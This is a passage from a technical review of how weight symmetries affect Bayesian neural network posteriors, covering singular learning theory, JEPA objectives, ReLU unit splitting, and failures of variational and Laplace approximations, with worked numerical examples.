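Data can still change our beliefs about w₁, but only by changing our beliefs about the slope. Suppose both weights have standard Gaussian priors and we learn that the slope is exactly 6. The distribution of w₁ then has two equal peaks, near 2.35 and −2.35, and further observations would not change it. Its variance is about 6.5, up from 1 under the prior. Learning the slope made w₁ more uncertain because a slope of 6 requires large weights but leaves their shared sign undetermined.

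Rügamer uses a deep linear network to show that the weights remain uncertain even after the function is known, and gives their total variance as the number of weights times the prior variance. This formula gives 2 for the two-weight network, which is correct only as an average over slopes drawn from the prior. For a slope of 6, the total variance is about 13.

The consequences are starker for a latent space that we can rotate. Let V be the weight matrix of the encoder's last layer and W the linear head. An isotropic prior is one that treats all directions alike, such as independent Gaussians with equal variance centered on zero. Replacing V with QV and W with WQ⁻¹ changes neither the likelihood nor this prior, so V and QV have the same posterior distribution. They must also have the same mean:

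E[V | D] = Q E[V | D], for every rotation Q

Choosing Q = −I gives E[V | D] = −E[V | D], so the posterior mean of V is zero, and the same argument applies to W. A network that uses the posterior mean of W as its head outputs zero for every input, even if the posterior predictive is perfect. For example, if the slope is 6, the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both predict 60 at x = 10, but their average, (0, 0), predicts 0.

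The posterior covariance of the latents is hardly more informative. By the same symmetry, the covariance matrix of g(x) is a multiple of the identity for every input x, so the coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. In the earlier example, two inputs had latents (3, 1) and (0, 2). If we know everything about that solution except its rotation, the posterior spreads the first latent evenly around a circle of radius √10, with mean (0, 0) and variance 5 in each coordinate. The outputs and the distance between the two latents remain certain.

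The Gaussian prior in these examples is already proper, so using a proper prior doesn't solve the problem. We could choose a prior that favors particular positions, but our conclusions about position would then come from that choice. Giving the coordinates unequal variances would still leave the posterior mean at zero, because V and −V would have the same prior density. A prior centered on a non-zero matrix would give a non-zero posterior mean, but the data would not determine the mean's direction.

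### A posterior that never shrinks to a point

In a regular statistical model, any two reasonable priors lead to nearly the same posterior once the dataset is large enough. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior after n observations approaches a Gaussian centered on the best estimate with covariance I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves around the true parameter. The width of the posterior therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

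The theorem requires the Fisher information to have an inverse. For the two-weight network with noise variance 1 and inputs whose mean square is 1, the Fisher information is

I = [[w₂², w₁w₂], [w₁w₂, w₁²]]

At (2, 3) the rows of the matrix are (9, 6) and (6, 4), and the determinant is 9·4 − 6·6 = 0. Multiplying the matrix by (2, −3), the direction of the hyperbola at that point, gives zero. The curvature in the perpendicular direction is 13, so with 10,000 observations the posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√130,000, or 0.003, across the hyperbola. Its spread along the hyperbola is the same as with 100 observations. Rügamer writes that the posterior does not "forget" the prior in directions of zero curvature.

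Any continuous symmetry makes the Fisher information singular in this way. It also makes the Jeffreys prior unusable. This prior is a standard choice designed to give the same conclusions however we parameterize a model. Its density is the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so in the two-weight network it is zero everywhere. For logistic networks, where the determinant is usually positive, Lee shows that the Jeffreys prior leads to an improper posterior.

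Permutations and sign flips are less harmful. The Fisher information can still be invertible at each copy of the solution. When it is, the posterior shrinks to a finite set of points, and each peak has the usual Gaussian shape.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how Bayesian models behave when the Fisher information is singular. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, also called the real log canonical threshold. We can define it by counting good settings. Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model with weights w, and let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is below ε. For small ε, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives

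V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, K is approximately quadratic, so the good settings form a small ellipsoid of radius about √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means that good settings are more plentiful.

For the two-weight network with a true slope of 6, K is (w₁w₂ − 6)²/2. The good settings form a thin strip around the hyperbola. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length hardly depends on ε, so λ is 1/2, whereas half the parameter count is 1. If the true slope is zero, the good settings lie near the two axes, with extra ones where the axes cross. Within the unit square, the pairs with a product below a small δ fill an area of δ(1 + ln(1/δ)). The logarithm means that m is 2, while λ is still 1/2.

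The learning coefficient replaces half the parameter count in two important formulas, which Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, set out. The first is for the marginal likelihood p(D), which Bayesians use to compare models:

−log p(D) = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here Sₙ is the average of minus the log-probability of the data under the true distribution. The second gives the expected prediction error, measured as the divergence from the true distribution to the posterior predictive:

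expected error ≈ λ/n

The two-weight network has λ = 1/2, so its expected error is about 1/(2n). A model whose only parameter is the slope has the same λ, so the redundant weight does not increase the prediction error to leading order, even though the posterior over weights never shrinks to a point.

Counting parameters can badly distort model comparison, though. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each model by (d/2) log n for its complexity. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, tests this on linear regressions with d coefficients of which only r combinations affect the output. In these models λ is exactly r/2, so BIC underestimates the log marginal likelihood by ((d − r)/2) log n. With six coefficients, one useful combination and 10,000 observations, the error is about 23, which corresponds to underestimating the marginal likelihood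 by a factor of about ten billion. In Rao's simulations, replacing d/2 with r/2 removed the trend in the error.

Exact learning coefficients are hard to calculate, but researchers have found them for some models with rotational freedom. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas for the factor model discussed above.

Ferry and colleagues study the low-rank adapters BC described above. A rank-8 adapter for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 16,000 trainable numbers. If the best update is zero, the classical formula for a product of two matrices gives λ = 3,992, well below 8,000, which is half the number of trainable numbers. One reason λ is so much lower is that the product is zero whenever B is zero on four of the eight inner dimensions and C is zero on the other four, which leaves about half the numbers free.

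Ferry and colleagues use a linear approximation to the rest of the network to prove that the classical formula holds if every relevant low-rank change to the matrix can be detected from the data. If the surrounding network makes some changes undetectable, the coefficient can differ from the one the formula gives. An adapter's complexity therefore depends on the surrounding network as well as on its own size.

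These results are about exact Bayesian posteriors with large datasets. Ordinary training instead follows a gradient to a single setting of the weights, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which setting training finds. The theory already includes a proper prior, which doesn't make the posterior shrink to a point. Changing the prior affects only the bounded term in the first formula, as long as the prior's density is smooth and positive around the best settings.

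### Losses that are not likelihoods

So far, every model has assigned a probability to the observed data. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) doesn't. It trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as two regions of the same image. From the latent sₓ of the first, called the context, a predictor network h tries to predict the latent s_y of the second, called the target. The basic loss is

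‖h(sₓ) − s_y‖²

A JEPA's loss resembles the squared error of a regression, except that the weights also determine the target s_y. In a regression, the data fix the targets, and exp(−loss) is proportional to a Gaussian likelihood.

Suppose we divide every latent by c and adjust the predictor to match. Both h(sₓ) and s_y shrink by a factor of c, so the loss shrinks by a factor of c². With c = 10, a loss of 4 becomes 0.04, and exp(−loss) rises from 0.018 to 0.961. The latents contain the same information as before, so the model has learned nothing new. In the limit, which researchers call collapse, the encoder maps every observation to the same point and the loss is zero.

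A likelihood can't behave this way, because for any fixed weights it has to be a probability density over possible observations, which integrates to 1. When the encoder is constant, exp(−loss) is 1 for every possible observation, so its integral over an unbounded space of observations is infinite.

For an encoder that maps observations one-to-one onto d-dimensional latents, the missing term is the logarithm of the factor by which the encoder changes volumes. Converting a density over latents into a density over observations requires multiplying by that factor, and dividing the latents by c lowers its logarithm by d log c. In the example above, with two-dimensional latents, shrinking by 10 raises −loss by 3.96 but lowers the missing term by 2 ln 10, or 4.61, so the true log-likelihood falls. The term keeps falling as c increases, while −loss can never rise by more than the original loss of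 4. Real JEPA encoders discard information, so they aren't one-to-one and this correction isn't available.

We could still multiply exp(−loss) by a proper prior and normalize the result, because exp(−loss) is at most 1. Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. It can be sensible when the loss measures errors against fixed data, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends the learning coefficient to such losses. For a basic JEPA with a Gaussian prior, however, the density is highest where all the weights are zero. That network has collapsed, so its loss is zero, and the proper prior adds to the problem because its density is also highest there.

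Practical JEPAs usually avoid collapse by changing the training procedure. They treat the target latent as a constant when computing gradients, and often produce it with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Gögl and Yau (2026) point out in *Var-JEPA* that the objective still admits constant solutions, even if training seldom reaches them. Other JEPAs add penalties that encourage each latent coordinate to vary and discourage correlations between coordinates.

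Var-JEPA instead adds decoders, which reconstruct the two observations from their latents. The model draws the context latent sₓ from a standard Gaussian, generates the target latent s_y from it through the predictor, and then generates each observation from its own latent with Gaussian noise. An extra latent variable covers whatever the context can't predict. These steps define a likelihood for the pair of observations, and training maximizes a lower bound on it, as in a variational autoencoder. Constant latents now score badly because the decoders can't reconstruct different observations from the same latents. Gögl and Yau note that if we weight the terms of the bound unequally, as is common in practice, the objective is no longer exactly a bound on the likelihood.

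They tested the role of reconstruction on simulated data in which each context belonged to one of two groups. With the full objective, a linear classifier could identify the group from the learned context latent 99.6% of the time. When they removed both reconstruction terms, its accuracy fell to 57.1%, not far above chance. The remaining terms kept the latents from shrinking to a point by holding their overall distribution close to a standard Gaussian, but the latents still contained little information about the input.

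Var-JEPA estimates a distribution over latents for each input but still trains a single setting of the weights. Because the model has a likelihood, adding a proper prior over the weights would give a proper posterior, provided the noise variances stay fixed. That posterior would not determine the axes of the context latent, because rotating the latent leaves its standard Gaussian prior unchanged, as in other variational autoencoders.

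## What does the weight posterior look like where it can be worked out?

When data determine a network's function but not its weights, the posterior over the weights that produce that function depends on the prior and the geometry of weight space. For networks with one hidden layer, we can calculate much of this posterior.

### A linear network with many hidden units

Kobialka and colleagues extend the two-weight network to M hidden units. If unit m has incoming weight aₘ and outgoing weight bₘ, the network computes

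f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M)x

The weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance τ². If the data determine that the slope is β, the posterior covers all weight settings whose products add up to β.

Every weight has a posterior mean of zero, as in the two-weight network. The covariance of aₘ and bₘ is also easy to find. The units are interchangeable, so each product aₘbₘ has the same expected value, and the products add up to β. Each must therefore average β/M, which is the covariance because the means are zero. The variance takes more work, but in a wide network it is close to the prior variance. With a slope of 6 and a prior variance of 1, the values are:

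| Hidden units | Variance of each weight | Covariance of aₘ and bₘ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.48 | 6 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A single hidden unit has to produce the whole slope of 6, so its two weights must be large and strongly correlated. With 100 units, each needs to contribute only 0.06 on average, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 1 for the product of two weights drawn from the prior. The data still determine the slope exactly, but this information is in the small covariances between the two weights of each unit, which add up to 6 over the 100 units. If we looked at the weights one at a time, we might conclude that the network had learned nothing.

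Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance "prior conformity" and give a local argument for it in general networks. They approximate the posterior around a good setting of the weights with a Gaussian. This Gaussian has exactly the prior variance in any direction where a small change to the weights leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged, and surplus units add more such directions.

### ReLU networks with exactly enough units

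Rügamer analyzes networks with p inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units, one output and no biases. Suppose the true function needs M hidden units, the network has exactly M, and no two true units have incoming weight vectors on the same line. The data then determine the weights up to permuting and rescaling the units. A Gaussian prior is highest at one point on each rescaling curve, where the length of a unit's incoming weight vector equals the magnitude of its outgoing weight. The posterior therefore has M! equally high peaks, or 120 for a network with five hidden units.

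Rügamer concludes that with unlimited data, these peaks become the equal spikes described earlier. If a network has two units with outgoing weights of 5 and 1, the first position holds each value half the time, so its mean is 3 and its variance is 4. The two positions have a covariance of −4, because one holds the 5 whenever the other holds the 1. With M units, the covariance between positions is −1/(M − 1) times the variance, so it approaches zero as the network gets wider, while the variance remains. A deep ensemble would have the same limiting distribution, but Rügamer restricts this claim to networks of exactly the right width with unlimited data.

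The posterior shrinks to spikes only if the prior also narrows as data accumulate. Under a fixed prior, each peak stays spread out along its rescaling curve. In the two-weight network with a slope of 6, for example, w₁ has a variance of about 0.25 around its positive peak.

Kobialka and colleagues prove an identity that leads to the same conclusion for ReLU units. For a unit with five inputs, one output and a prior variance of 1, the expected sum of the squared incoming weights exceeds the expected squared outgoing weight by exactly 4 on any dataset. At each of the M! spikes, the two quantities are equal. So the spikes are at the posterior's peaks but don't capture all of its width.

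### How surplus units share the work

A network with more units than it needs can divide a true unit's work among several copies. Suppose the true function needs one unit, with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 5, and the network has two. We can give 64% of the work to the first and 36% to the second by multiplying all the true unit's weights by √0.64 = 0.8 for one copy and by √0.36 = 0.6 for the other:

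| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Output at (1, 1) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True unit | (3, 4) | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| First copy | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 | 22.4 | 32 |
| Second copy | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 12.6 | 18 |

The copies' outputs add up to 35 and their squared weights to 50, so the split changes neither the likelihood nor the prior density. The same is true for any other shares that add up to 1. If both copies instead kept the incoming weights (3, 4) and we divided only the outgoing weight, into 3.2 and 1.8, the function would be the same, but the squared weights would add up to 63.48, so the prior density would be lower.

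Under a Gaussian prior too, one surplus unit is enough to connect solutions that would otherwise be isolated. Suppose a function needs two units and the network has three. Two of the network's units then share one role while the third fills the other, and there are six ways to assign them. Each assignment gives an arc of equally good settings that differ in how the two units split their role. The six arcs join end to end in a single loop. At each joint, one unit has a share of zero and could begin to share either role.

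More data would not settle the shares. According to Kobialka and colleagues and Rügamer, the shares c₁, …, c_k of k copies follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1. Its density is proportional to

c₁^(α−1) × c₂^(α−1) × … × c_k^(α−1), with α = (p + 1)/2

A large α favors nearly equal shares, while with a small α a few copies can account for most of the total. With five inputs, α is 3. If there are two copies, each copy's share then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

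As the number of copies, k, grows, each copy's weights shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√k. With five inputs, each copy's weights average 0.69 times those of the true unit when there are two copies, and 0.34 times when there are eight. The variance of each weight also falls, but there are more uncertain weights. Rügamer describes the uncertainty as redistributed rather than eliminated.

### Conditioning on a set with no volume

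The exact splits form a curve or surface with zero volume in weight space, so the posterior gives them zero probability. To define the distribution of shares along this set, we have to find the distribution inside a thin region around it and let the region shrink, and the result depends on the region's shape.

The same problem arises on a globe. Suppose we pick a point uniformly at random on the surface and learn that it lies on the Greenwich meridian. If this means within a kilometer of the meridian, every latitude is about equally likely. If it means within a hundredth of a degree of longitude, low latitudes are more likely, because the strip is widest at the equator and narrows to zero width at the poles.

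For the split units, a region of constant width gives equal probability to equal lengths or areas of the set. The shares then follow a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1/2. Kobialka and colleagues derive the same value from surface area. If we instead let each unit's direction vary by a fixed small angle, the region widens in proportion to the length of the unit's weight vector. A unit has p + 1 weights, so p directions are perpendicular to its weight vector, and the volume across them grows as the p-th power of the vector's length. This gives α = (p + 1)/2.

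Both papers define the region as a tube of constant width, but their derivations use the factor for the constant-angle version. The choice greatly affects the shares. With five inputs and two copies, the probability that one copy's share is less than a tenth is 1.7% if α is 3 and 41% if α is 1/2.

For the linear network, the data restrict the slope to a narrow range and so determine the shape of the region, which is why we didn't need to choose a convention. In a ReLU network the likelihood also determines the region's shape, but that shape is more complicated.

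A unit can also be surplus without being a copy. If its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can vary as freely as they do under the prior. Such settings usually have a lower prior density than the exact splits, but there is more room around them because only one weight has to be close to zero. A copy with five inputs has to match the direction of another unit's incoming weights, which imposes four conditions. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is local and does not determine the shape of the full posterior.

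### Simulated posteriors

Rügamer tested the theory on simulated data from a ReLU network with five inputs and five hidden units, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden units, and the datasets ranged from 64 to 16,384 observations. Rügamer sampled the weights with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starting each Markov chain from a separately trained network. NUTS follows gradients on long paths through weight space and tunes its step size automatically, while SGLD adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps.

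For networks with five units, the predictions converged to the true function and the predictive variance vanished as the dataset grew. The variance of the weights stayed constant when measured over the mixture of all orderings of the units, but vanished within a single ordering. This suggests that the spread from rescaling was small compared with the differences between units.

A single chain almost never shows this constant variance, because it tends to stay in one ordering of the units. To swap two units by small continuous steps, a chain would have to pass through a setting where the two are indistinguishable, and the probability of hitting such a setting is zero. NUTS does not strictly satisfy the assumptions of this argument, but its chains still changed ordering less than once on average at every width and dataset size. SGLD gave similar results.

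In the wider networks, Rügamer matched each unit to the true unit whose incoming weights pointed in the most similar direction, then compared the copies' shares with the Dirichlet prediction. The distributions agreed closely for groups of 2 to 14 copies. However, the calculation as the paper describes it normalizes the square roots of the shares instead of the shares themselves, so shares of 0.64 and 0.36 would become 0.57 and 0.43.

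A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring the size of each copy's weights relative to the true unit's. Both the average of this ratio and the average of its square matched the theory. The average square is weak evidence, because it equals 1/k under any distribution that is symmetric across the copies. The average ratio depends only slightly on α, and for two copies it should be 0.69 if α is 3 and 0.64 if α is 1/2.

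### Where the leftover uncertainty causes trouble

Two further experiments by Rügamer show how procedures that rely on the weights can go wrong even when predictions are good. The first concerns continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. A common method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each weight was for the first task and penalizes changes to the important ones during the second.

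Rügamer gave a network with 20 hidden units two tasks that needed the same five true units but combined them differently at the output. The standard calculation inflated the importance of groups of duplicate units about sevenfold, which made the network too rigid. Correcting for the duplicates lowered the root mean squared error on the second task by about 0.125 and helped at all five penalty strengths, from 1 to 100. The correction requires knowing which units are duplicates, which is easier in a simulation than in practice.

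The second experiment concerns when to stop collecting data or drawing samples. For a network with 40 hidden units, Rügamer increased the dataset in rounds from 64 to 16,384 observations. Uncertainty about the weights hardly changed, while a measure based on the network's function fell below a preset threshold in round five. Someone who waited to be certain about the weights would keep collecting data indefinitely.

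The usual convergence check for MCMC, R̂, compares the variance between chains with the variance within them. A value near 1 suggests that the chains have converged on the same distribution. Chains with different orderings of the hidden units have different weights, so R̂ can stay high even when their predictions match. Rügamer found that removing the between-chain variance due to splitting gave a better indication of convergence.

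R̂ can also be misleadingly low. Sommer and colleagues found that weights in later layers can vary so much within each chain that their R̂ falls. Averaging R̂ over all the weights can then make the whole network appear to have converged when the first layer has not.

### Deeper and larger networks

Rügamer's exact results apply to one hidden layer of ReLU units under a Gaussian prior. They extend easily to hidden units with biases, because a bias acts like the weight on an extra input that is always 1. This changes α from (p + 1)/2 to (p + 2)/2. A different prior could change the distribution of the shares altogether. In deeper networks, units can still permute and split, but combining layers adds redundancy that this theory does not cover, such as the hidden creases described earlier.

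One exact result does hold at any depth. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in one layer has the same effect on the output as doubling all the weights in another. The data therefore exert the same pull on the overall size of every layer. Kobialka and colleagues use this to prove that

expected sum of squared weights in a layer − τ² × number of weights in the layer

is the same for every layer when all the weights have prior variance τ². Suppose the prior variance is 1 and this difference is 40. A first layer with 80 weights would then have an average squared weight of 1.5, a middle layer with 256 weights would have 1.16, and an output layer with 16 weights would have 3.5. Larger layers should therefore look more like the prior.

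Samples from deeper networks show this pattern, although the identity does not strictly apply to those networks because they had biases. Kobialka and colleagues drew 10 million samples from 10,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers of 16 units, using a regression task on aircraft wing noise. The weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. The weights were still correlated in complex ways, so the data had still affected the posterior despite the resemblance to the prior.

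The units in this network have about 10⁵³ equivalent orderings, but the quality of its predictive distribution leveled off after roughly 10 to 20 chains. In earlier work with a seven-layer network, Sommer and colleagues found that different chains occupied separate regions in the first layer but overlapped much more in deeper ones. They suggest that the first and last layers have less freedom because these layers connect directly to the inputs and outputs.

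For larger networks, the evidence is less direct. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained 1,000 networks on each of three image-classification tasks. They used a tiny network with 392 parameters for one task and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, for the other two. They treated the trained networks as an estimate of the posterior. But training runs don't reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability, so these results describe where training ends up, which may differ from the posterior.

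Permutation symmetry was easy to see in the smallest example, 10,000 networks with two hidden units each. In a plot of one outgoing weight against the other, the main cluster of solutions appeared twice, as mirror images. Putting the units of every network in a standard order removed the duplicate.

The larger networks differed by much more than the order of their units. Laurent and colleagues measured how much pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers disagreed in their predictions on CIFAR-100 images. All pairs disagreed by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no sign that separate training runs were producing the same function. Among the 392-parameter networks, some pairs disagreed only half as much as the typical pair.

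Laurent and colleagues also ranked the units by their largest weights and tracked this order during training. In ResNet-18 the order changed a lot while the learning rate was high, but they saw no particular sign of permutations in the last phase of training. This agrees with Rügamer's finding that chains rarely leave their initial ordering.

The exact theory of splitting assumes that the weights have the smallest sum of squares that can produce the function. Laurent and colleagues also proved that, apart from degenerate cases, each network has exactly one rescaling that minimizes this sum, and they computed it for the 392-parameter networks. None of these networks had reached the minimum, although all had been trained with weight decay. This limits how far the theory applies to trained networks.

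## How does non-identifiability mislead approximate Bayesian inference?

All the weights on an orbit make the same predictions, so redundancy doesn't harm an exact average over the posterior. But for large networks we have to approximate the posterior, usually with a simpler shape such as a single Gaussian. A Gaussian can't bend along an orbit or match many separate peaks. It can put probability on weights beside or between the good solutions, and those weights compute different functions.

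### Variational inference with many equivalent peaks

To find the member q of its chosen family that is closest to the posterior, variational inference maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(q) = average over q of log p(D | w) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term measures how well q fits the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the prior, penalizes q for departing from the prior. The ELBO also equals log p(D) minus the divergence from q to the true posterior, so a higher ELBO means a better approximation. The usual family of independent Gaussians is called mean-field.

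Suppose the posterior has N equally high peaks, one for each ordering of the hidden units, and q sits on one of them. A mixture that gives equal weight to N copies of q, one on each peak, makes the same predictions and fits the data equally well. But the mixture is more spread out, so its divergence from the prior is smaller. *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets* (Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that the mixture's ELBO is higher than q's by an amount between 0 and log N.

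This difference affects training because it depends on q. When the copies are far apart, the difference is log N. When all the hidden units have the same distribution of weights, reordering them changes nothing, so the copies coincide and the difference is zero. Training a single Gaussian is therefore biased towards giving every unit the same distribution, and one way to do that is to return their weights to the prior, where they are all centered on zero.

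Kurle and colleagues tested this on 128 noisy points from a sinc curve (a central peak with ripples on either side), using a network with five hidden layers of 32 units. Here N is (32!)⁵ and log N is about 408, or 3.2 per data point. With a thousand times as much data, it would be 0.003 per point. This is consistent with the common finding that variational networks underfit most when the network is large and the dataset small. The standard method underfitted severely. The researchers then broke the permutation symmetry by adding fixed random connections that skip each layer. This gave a good fit, although the uncertainty estimates away from the data were still poor. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because skip connections may also make a network easier to train.

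### Continuous freedom and the return to the prior

A second paper gives an example that we can solve exactly. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, consider a model that predicts the average of K weights:

y = (w₁ + … + w_K)/K + noise

Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged. Each of the K weights has prior variance K, so their average has prior variance 1 for any K.

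With 100 observations and noise variance 1, the true posterior variance of the average is 1/101, or about 0.01. Each individual weight can still vary almost as much as under the prior, because the weights are negatively correlated and their deviations cancel. A mean-field Gaussian has no correlations, so it can narrow the average only by narrowing every weight. The best compromise gives the average a variance of K/(K + 100):

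| Weights | True variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

A mean-field Gaussian with the right predictive variance has a KL divergence from the prior of about 1.8 per weight, or 181 for 100 weights. For the true posterior, the total is only about 1.8. If all 100 observations equal 1, moving from the prior to a perfect fit improves the first term of the ELBO by at most 100. So with 100 weights, the mean-field Gaussian's KL penalty for correct predictions is larger than any possible improvement in the first term.

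A mean-field Gaussian with the right settings would predict well, so the problem here is the objective. Kurle and colleagues show that training finds those settings when the missing term, which they call the invariance gap, is added back. In this model, only the variance of the approximation reverts to the prior as K grows, although they describe the approximation as a whole as doing so. The mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO has exactly the same mean as the true posterior, whereas their formula shrinks the mean towards zero.

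In neural networks the collapse can be complete: Kurle and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Coker and co-authors that, for odd activation functions such as tanh, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the network gets wider. Kurle and colleagues connect this to their own example by noting that a unit's output on a given input stays the same if its incoming weights shift in any direction perpendicular to the previous layer's activations. For a whole dataset, the shift must be perpendicular to the activations on every input, so this freedom is largest when the layers are wide and the dataset is small. They had no efficient way to compute the missing term for a network.

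In *Liberty or Depth* (2020), Farquhar, Smith and Gal defend mean-field methods. They prove that a mean-field network with at least two hidden layers can approximate the predictions of any true posterior as closely as we like. They also sampled the true posteriors of small networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but slow form of MCMC, and fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with correlations and one without. Beyond two hidden layers, the Gaussian without correlations matched the samples about as well as the one with them.

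Kurle and colleagues answer that the theorem shows a good mean-field approximation exists, whereas their argument is about which approximation has the highest ELBO. Both can be true, because a mean-field approximation could make excellent predictions and still have a lower ELBO than one near the prior.

### Averaging over permutations

A Gaussian approximation q can also fail by settling between two peaks of the posterior. Textbooks often say that variational inference fits a single peak instead, because it heavily penalizes q for covering regions where the posterior is low. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, tested this on a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, starting q exactly on one of them. When the centers were less than about 5 apart, q moved to the midpoint and widened. Beyond that distance, it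 stayed on one peak.

For equivalent peaks, the midpoint can be useless. Gelberg and colleagues trained the network

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

on data from the function a|x|. One unit has to handle positive inputs and the other negative inputs, so the two solutions are (a, −a) and (−a, a). Their midpoint is (0, 0), which outputs zero everywhere.

Gelberg and colleagues also prove that in a wide hidden layer, some reordering of the units moves the weights only a short distance relative to their overall size. This is because among many units, two are likely to be similar, and swapping them changes little. But their experiment suggests that q merges peaks when they are close relative to their *width*, and the theorem doesn't show that they are that close.

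Their remedy is to train with the mixture over all orderings, which they call the symmetrized posterior. Making predictions doesn't require sampling from the mixture, because reordering the units doesn't change the function. The only change is a new term in the training objective, which measures how well we could tell which ordering a sampled set of weights came from. This term is the difference of up to log N described above. Because there are far too many orderings to enumerate, Gelberg and colleagues estimate the term by comparing each sample with K − 1 randomly chosen reorderings.

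The gains were small. On the two-weight network, the mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.12 when a was 0.2, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 0.19 for the standard method and 0.16 for the new one. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, accuracy was as follows, with K = 20:

| Hidden units | Standard mean-field | Averaged over permutations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.38% | 88.41% |
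| 10 | 93.22% | 93.22% |
| 20 | 94.84% | 94.91% |
| 30 | 95.43% | 95.55% |

The improvement grows with width, as the theory predicts, and at 30 units it is about five times the standard deviation across runs. The estimator may be one reason the improvement isn't larger. With K = 20, the estimated term can't exceed log 20, or 3.0, whereas the true term for 30 units can be as large as log 30!, or about 75. Gelberg and colleagues report that the estimate also gets noisier as the network grows, which limits the method to small networks for now.

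### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained solution, which avoids the choice between peaks. Continuous symmetries still make the approximation inaccurate, as in the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x.

Suppose the data determine that the slope is 6, the prior variance is 1 and training has stopped at (2, 3). The curvature across the hyperbola is large, so the Gaussian is very narrow in that direction. Along the hyperbola the data provide no curvature, so the Gaussian keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. But it extends along the straight tangent line, while the hyperbola curves away. A sample at distance t along the tangent has slope

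6 − (6/13)t²

Even with unlimited data, the average slope is therefore 5.54 instead of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.65. If training had stopped at (1, 6), which computes the same function, the average would be 5.84 and the standard deviation 0.23. At x = 10, the first Gaussian predicts 55 ± 7 and the second 58 ± 2, whereas the correct answer is 60 with no uncertainty.

The prior favors one point on each branch of the hyperbola, but Laurent and colleagues found that trained networks may not reach it. The result of approximate inference can therefore depend on where the optimizer stopped.

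*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses this picture to explain why the Laplace approximation works much better if, after fitting the Gaussian, we also replace the network with a linear approximation when making predictions. Researchers had already observed this improvement, but it was unclear why a second approximation should correct for the first.

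At (2, 3), the linear approximation to the slope is

6 + 3(w₁ − 2) + 2(w₂ − 3)

Moving along the tangent, in the direction (2, −3), changes the linearized network's slope by 3·2 − 2·3 = 0. The linearized network therefore computes 6x at every point on the tangent line, and only the spread across the line still affects predictions. With 100 observations, noise variance 1 and inputs whose mean square is 1, this spread gives the slope a variance of about 0.01 at both (2, 3) and (1, 6).

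The same reasoning works for any network. The derivatives of all the training outputs with respect to the weights form a matrix J. Small steps along the directions that J sends to zero, which make up its kernel, leave the training predictions unchanged, while steps in perpendicular directions change them. The Laplace Gaussian has the full prior variance throughout the kernel. This variance has no effect on the linearized network's training predictions, but the original network is nonlinear in its weights, so it can fit the training data badly when its weights are sampled from the Gaussian. The kernel can be large: a network with 44,000 weights, ten outputs and 1,000 training images has at least 34,000 kernel directions. When Roy and colleagues enlarged the training set, which shrinks the kernel, the ordinary Laplace approximation underfitted less.

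Besides the symmetries in the strict sense, the kernel contains directions that change the function only away from the training data. More data would determine the weights along these directions.

### Following the curve

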